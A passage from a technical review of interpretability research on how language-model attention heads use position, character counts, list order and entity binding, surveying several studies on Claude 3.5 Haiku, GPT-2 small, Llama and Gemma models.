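Suppose $|q|\,|k| = 10$, and both $\varphi$ and $\theta$ are 1 radian. The same query and key then give these scores:

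| Distance back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5.4 | 10.0 | 5.4 | −4.2 | −9.9 | 9.6 |

Suppose one feature supplies the whole query and another supplies the whole key. If both features are equally active in each case, their joint contribution is 10 when the tokens are adjacent and −9.9 when they are four apart. QK attribution can give the right contribution for the distance on a particular prompt if it includes the rotation. But neither feature encodes the distance, so a list that pairs the two features with a contribution of 10 doesn't show that the score depends on the tokens being adjacent.

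The list can also miss a positional score altogether. If the query and key come from a part of the residual stream that is the same at every token, the score appears among the bias terms and no feature pair accounts for it.

If the rotation favours short distances, it could make a first name attend to the nearest of several titles. The feature pairs found by Kamath and colleagues don't explain this preference. One could test whether the rotation has this effect by recomputing a pair's contribution at several distances while keeping both activations fixed.

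### Previous-token heads

The pair of coordinates in the table is nearly a previous-token head, because its score peaks at a distance of 1. But it also scores 9.6 at a distance of 7, where the rotation is almost a full turn. Adding a second pair that turns half as fast, and also peaks at a distance of 1, would bring the total to 20 for the previous token and −0.3 for the token seven places back. The total rises again to 18.8 at a distance of 14, so a head needs several pairs with different speeds to attend reliably to one position.

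Slow pairs do little to single out the previous token. If a pair turned by only 0.001 radians per token, its score would differ by about 0.000005 between the previous token and the one before it. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) found a previous-token head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that relies mostly on the fastest rotations. The paper also proves that rotary encoding can make such patterns arbitrarily sharp. In the example with two pairs, the previous token scores 5.8 points higher than its neighbours, and doubling the length of the query vectors would double this gap.

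A head that attends to the previous token does not always rely on position alone, as with the heads that link "Aunt" to "Sally". Path patching can miss attention that depends only on position, because it is the same in any two prompts with the same length and layout.

### Counting characters in a line

Models also use kinds of position that their positional encodings don't supply, such as the number of characters so far in a line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line and determine whether the next word fits, although its input tokens don't come with character counts.

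In the researchers' main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the last line so far ends with "also called" at character 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters including the space and full stop, so Haiku predicts a newline. When the passage describes tin instead, the next word fits and Haiku writes it. On prose that the researchers wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku usually broke lines in the right place by the third line.

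Ten features in the early layers represent the character count. Each is active over a range of counts, and the ranges overlap and get wider as the count grows. On the word "called", for example, one feature for about 35–55 characters and another for about 45–65 are both active. Together the features trace a smooth curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between the average residual streams for each count from 1 to 150, and the averages form a twisting line within those dimensions. The twisting keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without requiring very long vectors for the large ones. Newline tokens have a separate family of features for the width of the line they end.

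Attention compares the current character count with the line width. Boundary heads, as Gurnee and colleagues call them, attend from the current token to the previous newline. The query reflects the character count, the key reflects the line width, and the QK matrix rotates one curve against the other so that each count matches a slightly larger width. Gurnee and colleagues measured the alignment using probes, simple classifiers trained to read the count or width from the residual stream. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the two sets of probes peaks at only about 0.25, where the count equals the width. After the boundary head's query and key matrices transform the probes, the similarity reaches almost 1 where the count is a little below the width. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full, whatever its width.

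This resembles rotary encoding, except that features carry the quantities being compared, so QK attribution can reveal the comparison. On the aluminum prompt, the top query feature was for a current count of 35–50 characters, and the top key feature was for a previous line of 40–60 characters.

A boundary head measures the space left in the line by how much it attends to the newline, rather than choosing between several answers to copy. A frozen graph treats this measurement as a constant. The current character count acts on the boundary heads through their queries, so its effect has no edge in the graph. The first attribution graph that Gurnee and colleagues computed had several edges from the previous newline to features that predict a newline. On their own, these edges suggest that the model breaks the line because there was a line break earlier.

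The graph explains the final decision better. Its most influential feature is active when the next word would overrun the line, and the two largest inputs to that feature are ordinary linear effects from a boundary-detecting feature and a feature for saying "aluminum".

The output of a single boundary head would be ambiguous. In the researchers' example, a head's output is similar with 5 characters left in the line and with 17. Haiku has sets of about three such heads in a layer, each peaking at a different distance from the end of the line, and their summed output differs between these cases.

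### How the model builds the count

The character count comes mostly from heads in the first layer. Each head attends to the previous newline for some number of tokens, then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. Suppose a head attends to the newline for 4 tokens and then spreads its attention over the last 8. Tokens average about four characters, so the head writes a count of about 16 while it attends to the newline. Once it no longer attends to the newline at all, at least 12 tokens must have passed, so it writes about 48. It also adjusts the count for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

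Each head alone gives a crude estimate of the character count, but heads with different ranges together give a good one. The outputs of five first-layer heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

These heads show the limits of explaining attention by features. A breakdown of the attention scores might well show that newlines attract attention, but when a head stops attending to the newline depends on how many tokens have passed. The researchers established this behaviour by averaging attention patterns over many prompts. This method describes the rule but doesn't identify what in the queries and keys produces it.

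### Testing the counting mechanism

Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that hold the character count from one early layer. This greatly worsened Haiku's predictions only where the next token was a newline, so the model uses these dimensions mainly to break lines.

They then changed the count on the aluminum prompt. At the last two tokens, in three adjacent early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different one. Doing this in only six dimensions changed whether Haiku broke the line. A similar substitution in the dimensions for the number of characters remaining also controlled the prediction.

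These experiments are good evidence that the model uses the counts, but they don't isolate the effect of the boundary heads' queries, because every component that reads the altered residual stream receives the new count. Replacing the count only in those queries would test the role of attention more directly.

Another experiment changed the attention patterns by altering the prompt. Some counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but sometimes attend to the characters "@@" instead. In records of code changes, "@@" can mark a place where it makes sense to restart the count. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line lengths, the heads attended to it and Haiku no longer predicted the newline correctly.

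The researchers tried 180 two-character sequences to see whether any odd insertion would do this. Most lowered the probability of a newline somewhat from 0.79 but left it as the top prediction. A few, mostly symbols used in code, badly disrupted the prediction. The more a sequence drew attention away from its usual targets, the more it tended to affect the prediction. This is a correlation, and the inserted characters could also have affected the output in other ways. However, the researchers had predicted the effect from what the heads do.

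It is less clear how far the account applies to other models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compared open models on the same kind of task and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model places newlines. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeated part of Anthropic's study on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and disputed one of the findings.

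### A line-width head with other jobs

Even in Haiku, a head involved in line breaking may do unrelated things elsewhere. Luger and colleagues looked at one of the early heads that compute line width and found three behaviours across ordinary text:

- it attends from a newline to an earlier newline, which helps to measure the line between them;
- it attends between the parts of a year, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776, which the tokenizer splits in two;
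- it attends between the parts of a long word, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. Most examples the researchers looked at fitted one of the three, so they are fairly confident the head does several distinct jobs.

When the prompt contained a year, QK attribution paired a query feature for the year's last three digits with a key feature for the token "1". This suggests that the head should respond to every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Nothing in the attributions or attention patterns had indicated this cutoff, and the researchers don't explain it.

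A correct explanation of one attention score therefore may not generalise, even to a very similar prompt. The feature pair also does not account for distance. If a text contained several separate "1" tokens, the pair would match all of them, and something else would have to direct the head to the one next to "776".

### Choosing an item by its place in a list

Some heads use a token's place among other items. The clearest early evidence comes from the indirect-object circuit, in which S-inhibition heads steer the name-mover heads' attention away from the repeated name. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) examined the signal between these heads in GPT-2 small.

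They used singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W_O W_V = \sum_r s_r\, u_r v_r^\top .$$

Each part reads one direction of the residual stream, $v_r$, and writes along another, $u_r$, with strength $s_r$. For each S-inhibition head, one or two parts interacted with a name mover's QK matrix far more strongly than the rest. Deleting the strongest part of a single head generally reduced the name mover's preference for the right name by 7–14%.

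The researchers then replaced a head's whole output with a vector along one of these directions. Depending on the sign and size of the vector, the name mover avoided either the first name in the sentence or the second, regardless of which one was repeated. The inserted vector contained no information about the names in the prompt, so it must specify a position.

They tested whether the pointer works for longer lists, using prompts that mention several objects and then repeat all but one in a different order. The model has to name the missing object. They made 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. Adjusting one direction could make the name mover attend to the first or last object, but not reliably to those in between. Adjusting three directions together, from two of the heads, let them select objects by their place in the list. Each place had its own region of this three-dimensional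 space, but the regions shrank as the list grew and began to break up around nine or ten objects.

Setting the three directions to match the correct answer's position raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, it raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. Merullo and colleagues suggest that longer lists are hard partly because this space gets crowded. The improvement shows that the signal can steer the model to the right object, but it is weaker evidence about why the model fails unaided, because the researchers had to know the answer to choose the setting.

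The pointer acts through the name mover's query, a link that frozen graphs omit. Merullo and colleagues' method finds this link, but they can't apply it to queries and keys in models with rotary encoding. These models have a different QK matrix for each distance between tokens, so there is no single matrix to compare with an earlier head's output.

Larger models also represent order explicitly. Gurnee and colleagues found features in Haiku for the row and column numbers of a table, and in larger tables the representations of these numbers lie on curves like those for character counts. They did not trace how attention heads use these features. Ordinal cues also help models bind attributes to entities.

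### Before or after "and"

A signal that seems to encode position may depend on a particular word. Wang and colleagues concluded that the S-inhibition heads receive information about the position of the first "John", but they did not work out how the model represents it. The model could represent it as the position in the text, the distance between the two mentions of "John", or the order of the names.

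Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features in the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention layers. In layer 5, which contains induction heads, they removed one feature at a time and found three that noticeably affected the choice between the names. All three were active on repeated tokens that had appeared earlier just before or after "and".

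They tested this idea without using the features. At the second "John", they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 with outputs from a very different prompt, which had new names, extra text at the start and more text between the two mentions of the repeated name. They preserved only whether that name first came before or after "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured against a baseline in which those outputs were zero. When they instead used a prompt that differed from the original only in replacing "and" with "alongside", the model kept only 43%.

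This rules out distance and absolute position as the main signal. It also counts against a general label such as "second name in the sentence", which "alongside" would not have changed. The remaining 43% suggests that "and" isn't the only cue, unless the model treats "alongside" as a weaker form of "and".

The result also affects how to interpret the pointer experiments. In "John and Mary", the first name also comes before "and", so a vector that makes the name mover avoid the first name could encode either that it is first or that it precedes "and". Neither fact would be enough to tell apart all the objects in a longer list.

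Kissane and colleagues explain what the heads write at the second "John", but say they leave the QK circuits unexplained. Their method for tracing features back through the attention layers also freezes the attention patterns.

### Why averaging over positions hides these steps

Automatic circuit searches can miss such steps even when they measure effects on attention. Edge attribution patching, introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), usually gives each edge a single score, summed over all token positions in the prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors that this causes.

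Summing an edge's effects across positions can mislead the search in two ways. Effects with opposite signs can cancel. If an edge helps the right answer by 5 at the second "John" and hurts it by 4.8 elsewhere, the total is 0.2 and the search will probably discard the edge. Summing can also overrate edges with small effects at many positions. An edge that contributes 1 at each of 20 positions scores 20 and outranks one that contributes 10 at the single position where the model selects its answer.

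Haklay and colleagues measured both errors on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Allowing scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, whereas rankings from different data samples, scored the same way, differed by only 3.9%. For overrating, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

Their own method gives each head separate query, key and value edges for every pair of positions. To score a key edge, for example, they replace the key at one earlier token with its value from a contrast prompt, leave the other keys alone and recompute the softmax exactly. If this changes the head's output at position $t$ from $z_t$ to $z_t^*$, the estimated effect on the metric $M$ is

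$$(z_t^* - z_t)^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial z_t}.$$

For a query edge, the method changes the query only in its score with one chosen token. The result shows which head was involved and which token's score mattered. Like AtP*, the method avoids taking a gradient through a saturated softmax.

On prompts that ask for a year later than a given one, the position-aware circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the older kind, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. They were also much smaller at high faithfulness on the indirect-object task and a test of gender bias, including in Llama-3-8B.

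All the prompts about years have the same number of tokens, so the fifth token always has the same role. In less regular data, the researchers group tokens into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They had a language model propose and apply the labels. When they also told it which tokens most affected the target model's output, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human-designed labels.

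The spans must come in the same order in every prompt. If the labels are "repeated name" and "other name", sentences that begin "John and Mary" and sentences that begin "Mary and John" need separate analyses. Separating them is probably right anyway, because the circuit GPT-2 small uses for this task depends heavily on which name comes first.

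## Entity binding and variable lookup

After the text "Ann has the pen. Bob has the cup. Bob has the", the next word should be "cup". To predict it correctly, a model has to represent that the pen goes with Ann and the cup goes with Bob. Researchers call this binding, and they usually call the people "entities" and their possessions "attributes". The same problem comes up in tables, computer code and, on one account, multiple-choice questions.

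A head that copies whichever object it attends to could copy either "pen" or "cup", so copying alone can't choose between them. Suppose you change the last "Bob" to "Ann", which makes "pen" the right answer. Attention only runs backwards, so everything the model computes up to the second full stop stays the same, including the values at "pen" and "cup". The tokens after that point must determine which object the model retrieves, most simply by changing where heads attend.

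### What a frozen graph would show

A frozen graph of this prompt would have an edge from "cup" to the "cup" logit, and probably a weaker one from "pen" to the "pen" logit. Features for "has the" might raise the logits of many things a person could have. But the last "Bob" would have no edge that explains the preference for "cup", because its effect runs through queries.

The two edges could be nearly equal. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tests small language models on prompts that say where two people live and then ask about one of them. In Pythia 1B, the correct city had a higher logit than the other city on 73.2% of prompts, compared with about 91% in OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The five Pythia heads that scored highest in the paper's screen gave roughly 30–40% of their attention to the correct city and 20–34% to the wrong one. If full attention to either city added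 4 to its logit, attention weights of 0.35 and 0.27 would produce edges of 1.40 and 1.08. The graph would not explain the resulting gap of 0.32 in favour of the correct city.

Listing the heads behind each edge doesn't fill this gap. *Circuit Insights* (2025) computes how much each earlier token contributes to a feature through a particular head, but it also treats attention as constant.

A model could complete the example prompt without binding people to objects. "Bob has the" appeared earlier, followed by "cup", so an induction head that matched all three words would predict the answer. Researchers therefore usually ask a question in different words. They may also ask for the entity, as in "Who has the cup?", where the answer comes before the word that identifies it and an induction head would attend to the wrong place.

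### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA-30b texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. The texts name neither city, so the model can't answer "Bangkok" by copying a word from them.

They proposed that the model marks both members of a pair with a shared tag, which they call a binding identifier. If $e$ is the entity and $a$ the attribute of pair number $k$, the activations at the two tokens are

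$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

The vectors $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ depend on the pair's number $k$ but not on the words in the pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the attribute whose vector matches Bob's.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags for the second and first pairs by averaging over 500 samples. They added this difference to the activations of the first attribute and subtracted it from those of the second, which should swap the tags without changing the countries. They did the same for the people. The table shows the model's accuracy against the pairs stated in the text.

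| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of tags made the model answer with the other person's city almost every time. Swapping both sets restored the right answers, as expected if only the match between tags matters. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

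The attribute's tag would act through an attention head's key, and the query would contain the tag of the person in the question. The head would then copy the attribute. Feng and Steinhardt only speculate that attention heads compare the tags, and their interventions change everything computed from a token, so keys and values change together. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) instead changes the query side by swapping the average vectors for the two pairs at the entity in the question, leaving the earlier text unchanged.

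The tags aren't simply token positions. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position encoding so that the two people, or the two countries, appeared to have swapped places, the answers hardly changed. The tags also seem fairly general. On texts with three pairs, they replaced the tags with tags from other tasks. Tags from a task about fruit gave an accuracy of 0.80, and tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71, compared with 0.88 for the original task's own tags and 0.33 for guessing. Tags from short biographies gave only 0.47. The mechanism appeared in all the sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA models they tried, although one question-answering task involved a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

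### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, broke retrieval into more steps. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. Most of the published detail comes from Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

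A lookback starts when the model copies the same information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token alongside the payload, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, sits at the token where the model needs the payload. The pointer enters an attention head's query and the address enters its key, so the two match and the head copies the payload. An ordinary induction circuit makes only one such copy, from a token to the next token, and its query comes from the repeated token itself.

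In the example, the information in question is an ordering ID, which represents whether a character, object or drink came first or second. The model answers in two lookbacks:

1. At "coffee", the model gathers the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup, alongside the ordering ID of the drink.
2. The question brings copies of the IDs for Carla and the cup to the last token.
3. In the binding lookback, these match the IDs at "coffee", and the model copies the drink's ordering ID, "second".
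4. In the answer lookback, "second" becomes part of the query, matches the same ID in the key at "coffee", and the model copies the word "coffee".

The best evidence for the two stages comes from replacing the last token's residual stream with the one from another story, which reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks. From layer 56 onwards, the replacement made the model answer "tea", the right answer to the other story, in all 80 test cases. Between layers 34 and 52, however, it made the model answer "beer", which was the right answer to neither story. The transplanted vector evidently specified that the model should retrieve the first drink, and the model retrieved the first drink in the original text.

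The researchers found the addresses by replacing the two drinks' residual streams with those from a story that told the same events in the opposite order. The answer flipped when they did this in layers 33–38. Changing the characters and containers at their first mention also flipped the answer, but only if the researchers held the drinks' residual streams fixed, because otherwise the pointer and address changed together and still matched.

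A third type of lookback comes in when the story says that one character can see the other. It gives an even clearer sign of matching between queries and keys. The researchers took activations from a story in which the character could see the other's actions and inserted them into one in which she couldn't:

| Layers | Sentence about visibility changed | Question and answer tokens changed | Both changed |
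|---|---|---|---|
| 10–23 | Works | No effect | Works |
| 24–31 | No effect | No effect | Works |
| After 31 | No effect | Works | Works |

In the middle layers, neither change alone had the expected effect on the answer. This would happen if an address in the sentence had to match a pointer in the question. The payload is less certain. It is probably the ordering ID of the character being observed, but two characters aren't enough to establish this.

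A frozen graph would include the copying in each lookback but not the matching. For the question about Carla, it could show "coffee" passing an ordering ID to the last token. However, pruning could well remove this route, just as it could remove the route that steers the name movers in GPT-2 small.

All these experiments replace parts of the residual stream, so they locate the pointers and addresses but don't identify the heads that compare them. Path patching into single queries and keys could identify those heads.

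### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

With only two characters, it is hard to tell what a pointer refers to. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) separates three possibilities by using longer lists and a contrast prompt where each would lead to a different answer.

In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the contrast prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers took the residual stream at the last token of the contrast prompt, just before the model retrieves an answer, and put it into the run on the original prompt.

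| Mechanism | In the query | In the key at the answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | The place of the pair in the list ("second") | The pair's place | "jam" |
| Lexical | The entity in the question ("Ann") | The entity that goes with the answer | "ale" |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the answer ("pie") | The answer's own identity | "pie" |

In each case, the model then copies the word it attends to. None of the three predictions is "tea", so a failed swap would also be visible.

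The reflexive mechanism, in which the model seems to need the answer in order to find it, exists because attention only runs backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the token "tea" can store the information that it goes with Tim, so a question about Tim can find it lexically. But "Tim" can't store anything about "tea", which comes later. The model instead answers "Who loves tea?" using a pointer to "Tim" stored at "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, it collects this pointer and passes it to the last token, which uses it to find "Tim".

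Since "pie" was also the right answer to the contrast prompt, the swap might have transplanted the answer itself. To rule this out, the researchers changed that answer to "cod", which didn't appear in the original text. The model did not answer "cod", so the swap had moved a pointer, which had no target in the original text. When they repeated the swap one layer later, after retrieval had begun, the model did answer "cod".

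They also blocked attention between chosen tokens in Gemma-2-2b-it while it answered questions about which object is in which box. When the answer came first in its pair, stopping the entity in the question from attending to its earlier mention and the token after that mention in layers 8–12 reduced accuracy to 6%, as the reflexive account predicts. When the answer came second, accuracy was still 90% even with the entity in the question blocked from attending to any entity in the list at every layer. A lexical query depends only on the word in the question, so this blocking would not disrupt it.

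### How the mix changes with more pairs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and in two of them varied the list length from 3 to 20 groups of entities. Retrieval by position worked well for the first and last groups at every length, but got worse for the middle groups as the list grew. With 20 groups, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2b-it's answers in the middle, and many other answers came from groups near the position it indicated. Merullo and colleagues saw similar crowding in GPT-2 small's signal for list order.

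The lexical and reflexive mechanisms became dominant in the middle of the list. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer was the last entity in its group, and the reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer was the first. Both contributed when the answer was in between.

The researchers then fitted a formula to Gemma's answers on lists of 20 groups. If the positional signal points to group $i_P$, the lexical signal to $i_L$ and the reflexive signal to $i_R$, the logit for the entity in group $i$ is

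$$Y_i = w_{pos}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{lex}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{ref}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

The positional term is a bell curve centered on group $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ changes with position. The other two terms each raise the logit of exactly one group, with a weight that depends on that group's position in the list.

They scored the formula by how closely its predicted probabilities matched the model's, with 1 as a perfect match:

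| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| One exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

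Assuming that the model always looks up one exact position gave worse predictions than treating every group as equally likely. The full formula predicted the results very well for combinations of positions held out of the fit. But the researchers fitted it to probabilities averaged over many prompts, so it describes how the signals trade off on average and may not explain a particular answer.

The swaps also put the three signals in conflict, which ordinary prompts don't do. In an ordinary prompt where Ann loves ale, all three signals lead to "ale", and the researchers found that the model answers very reliably when the signals agree. A frozen graph would show the same edge from "ale" to its logit whichever signals had guided the attention. Removing one signal at a time might not reveal which ones did, because another could keep the head's attention in place.

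### Binding subspaces in queries and keys

The experiments described so far changed whole activations or parts of the residual stream. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looked for binding signals directly in the queries and keys of individual heads.

Their method compares a query $q$ with two sorts of key. One sort, $k^+$, matches the query in the property of interest, and the other, $k^-$, doesn't. Everything else should be the same on average. The contrastive covariance is

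$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big].$$

Suppose the text has two pairs, and a head's queries and keys have just two coordinates. The first coordinate is +1 for the first pair and −1 for the second. The second coordinate represents something unrelated. The product of the first coordinates is always 1 for the right pair and −1 for the wrong one, while the averages of all the other products are the same in both cases and cancel. This leaves

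$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has rank 1, so the head compares order along a single direction in the query and a single direction in the key. In a real head, singular value decomposition finds the directions in the query and the matching directions in the key. Unlike QK attribution, this method doesn't require a trained dictionary of features, but the researcher has to decide in advance which property to look for.

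Lee and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. They used texts describing nine objects in nine labelled boxes, followed by a question about which box held one of the objects. In Llama, nine heads attended to the right box at least 30% of the time. The subspace for order usually had two or three dimensions, while the subspace for the object's identity, which corresponds to lexical retrieval, usually had nine or ten.

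On 1,000 new prompts, they swapped the coordinates in these subspaces between the keys of the right box and a randomly chosen wrong box. Swapping either the order or the lexical coordinates moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping coordinates in random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect.

This is probably the most direct evidence that binding signals act through keys, and it concerns the step that a frozen graph leaves out. But Lee and colleagues measured attention, not the model's answer, and they didn't look for the reflexive signal. Some attention also stayed where it was, so the heads may use other properties that nobody has looked for yet.

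Researchers can use the same subspaces to split an attention score into an order part, a lexical part and a remainder. In one example, the order part wrongly favoured one box and the lexical part wrongly favoured another, errors that the final attention weights could easily have hidden. The lexical part was larger overall, though perhaps only because it has more dimensions. If the two subspaces overlap, the split also depends on which part the researcher removes first.

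It's less clear whether dictionary features would find the same signals. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* trains a small two-layer transformer on a task of this kind. The first layer writes an address that is roughly the sum of an entity vector and a relation vector, and keeps the payload separate. The second layer matches queries to these addresses. One question in the paper is whether sparse autoencoders recover such representations. If they don't, QK attribution could leave much of a binding score in its error terms or spread it over features with misleading labels.

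Model families may also differ in where the binding signal is easiest to see. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied texts in which the pairs change, so the model has to update a binding before using it. They found a compact circuit of attention heads that does this in both Gemma and Llama models. The binding signal was clear in both queries and keys in Gemma, but was mainly in the keys in Llama.

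### Looking up variables in short programs

Finding the value of a variable in a program poses the same problem as the sentence about Ann and Bob. When variables are assigned to other variables, finding one value can require several lookups in a row. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer from scratch on such programs to see how this ability develops.

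Each program has 16 assignments and a final line that names a variable. The model must follow a chain of one to four assignments to find that variable's value, a digit from 0 to 9, and output it. The other lines contain distracting chains, some of which branch off from the correct one. The model has 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, and the researchers trained it on 450,000 programs.

Its accuracy rose in three phases:

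- Up to step 800, the model learned to output a digit but not which one, and its accuracy was about 12%.
- From about step 1,200 to step 14,000, accuracy was around 56%. The model mostly gave the number on the first line, or the one on the second line if there was one. This works surprisingly often because long chains tend to start near the top of the program.
- From about step 34,000, accuracy rose to 99%, and it eventually passed 99.9% on new programs, whatever the length of the chain.

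One of the researchers' programs contains the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, and then asks for z. The chain works as follows:

| Token that needs a value | Name to look up | Where the model finds it | What it copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "b" in q = b | b | At "8" in b = 8 | 8 |
| "q" in z = q | q | At "b" in q = b, which now holds 8 | 8 |
| "z" in the last line | z | At "q" in z = q, which now holds 8 | 8 |

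The model then copies the 8 to the colon after "z" and outputs it. To follow the number through the model, the researchers changed the 8 to a different digit and inserted the resulting activations into the original run, one token and layer at a time. The tokens and layers where this changed the answer followed the chain. Different heads contributed most at different stages, but head 3 of layer 8 took part in both the second and third lookups, so the model reuses at least some of its components from one link to the next.

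Each token to the right of an equals sign also holds the name of the variable on the left. The researchers found separate subspaces for values and names, and swapped each one between pairs of programs. Swapping the value subspace changed the answer as intended in 92.17% of cases, and swapping the name subspace did so in 87.08%. This fits lexical retrieval, in which the query and key contain the variable's name and attention copies its value. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the keys, because it changes the residual stream that the whole next layer reads.

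Clusters in a plot are weaker evidence than interventions. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) also finds tight clusters for each variable in a model that reads code, after using a classifier to select the 30 dimensions that best predict the variable's name. Selecting dimensions this way favours separate clusters whether or not the model uses those dimensions to retrieve values.

A frozen graph would be more useful on these programs than on the sentence about Bob. It could show the 8 moving from one line to the next, and a reader could work out the chain from its route. Even after training, when the answer is on the first line, the model often skips the chain and sends the number straight to the final colon in the second layer (layer 1, counting from 0). The graph would show this shortcut as a direct edge.

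The graph would still leave out the names, which affect the answer through queries and keys. If the program also contained the line c = 3, changing q = b to q = c should make the answer 3, but the frozen graph computed before that change would not predict this.

### Where the accounts conflict

Binding identifiers and ordering IDs may be the same thing. Feng and Steinhardt defined an identifier by the number of its pair and estimated it by averaging over pairs in the same place, so their identifiers could well represent order. Their finding that the model is insensitive to changes in token position is consistent with this, because a model can compute early on that Bob belongs to the second pair and keep that information even if the token appears to move.

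The studies disagree about whether order is enough. Feng and Steinhardt's averages contained no information about particular names, yet swapping them reversed almost every answer, so lexical matching can't have had much influence in that experiment. But in Lee and colleagues' experiment, neither order nor identity alone moved most of the attention. The number of pairs probably explains much of the difference, because order can become unreliable in the middle of a list, and a list of two pairs has no middle. The two experiments also used different models, tasks and measurements, so the comparison is only suggestive. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give better evidence because they changed the length of the list while keeping the model and task the same.

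Their results also suggest that the model may follow order when signals conflict without needing it. In short lists, a transplanted positional signal usually determined the answer. But when the researchers blocked the entity in the question from attending to the list, which should have stopped it from finding its position there, accuracy was still 90% if the answer came second in its pair. The lexical signal was probably enough for most of those questions. Setting two signals against each other shows which one is stronger, but researchers have to remove a signal to test whether the model can do without it.

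No experiment described here changes one binding signal in the keys of chosen heads and then records the answer. Kamath and colleagues ran this kind of experiment for "Aunt Sally", and Lee and colleagues' subspaces would make it possible for binding. For the prompt "Ann has the pen. Bob has the cup. Who has the cup?", one could swap only the order coordinates in the keys at "Ann" and "Bob", leaving the attention values unchanged. If the model then answered "Ann", the order signal in the keys would be selecting the name.

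## Choosing an answer option and judging a statement

Multiple-choice questions also require binding, because the model has to link each letter to the text beside it. It must also work out which text is right. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The prompt stopped just before the answer's letter, and Haiku completed it with "B".

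### The frozen graph and the conjecture

The frozen graph traces Haiku's answer "B" back to option B in the prompt, but it doesn't explain why Haiku chose that option. The main path runs through a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which is active on the correct option and raises the "B" logit. Another path runs directly from the "B" label, and some of the effect passes through a feature for saying "B".

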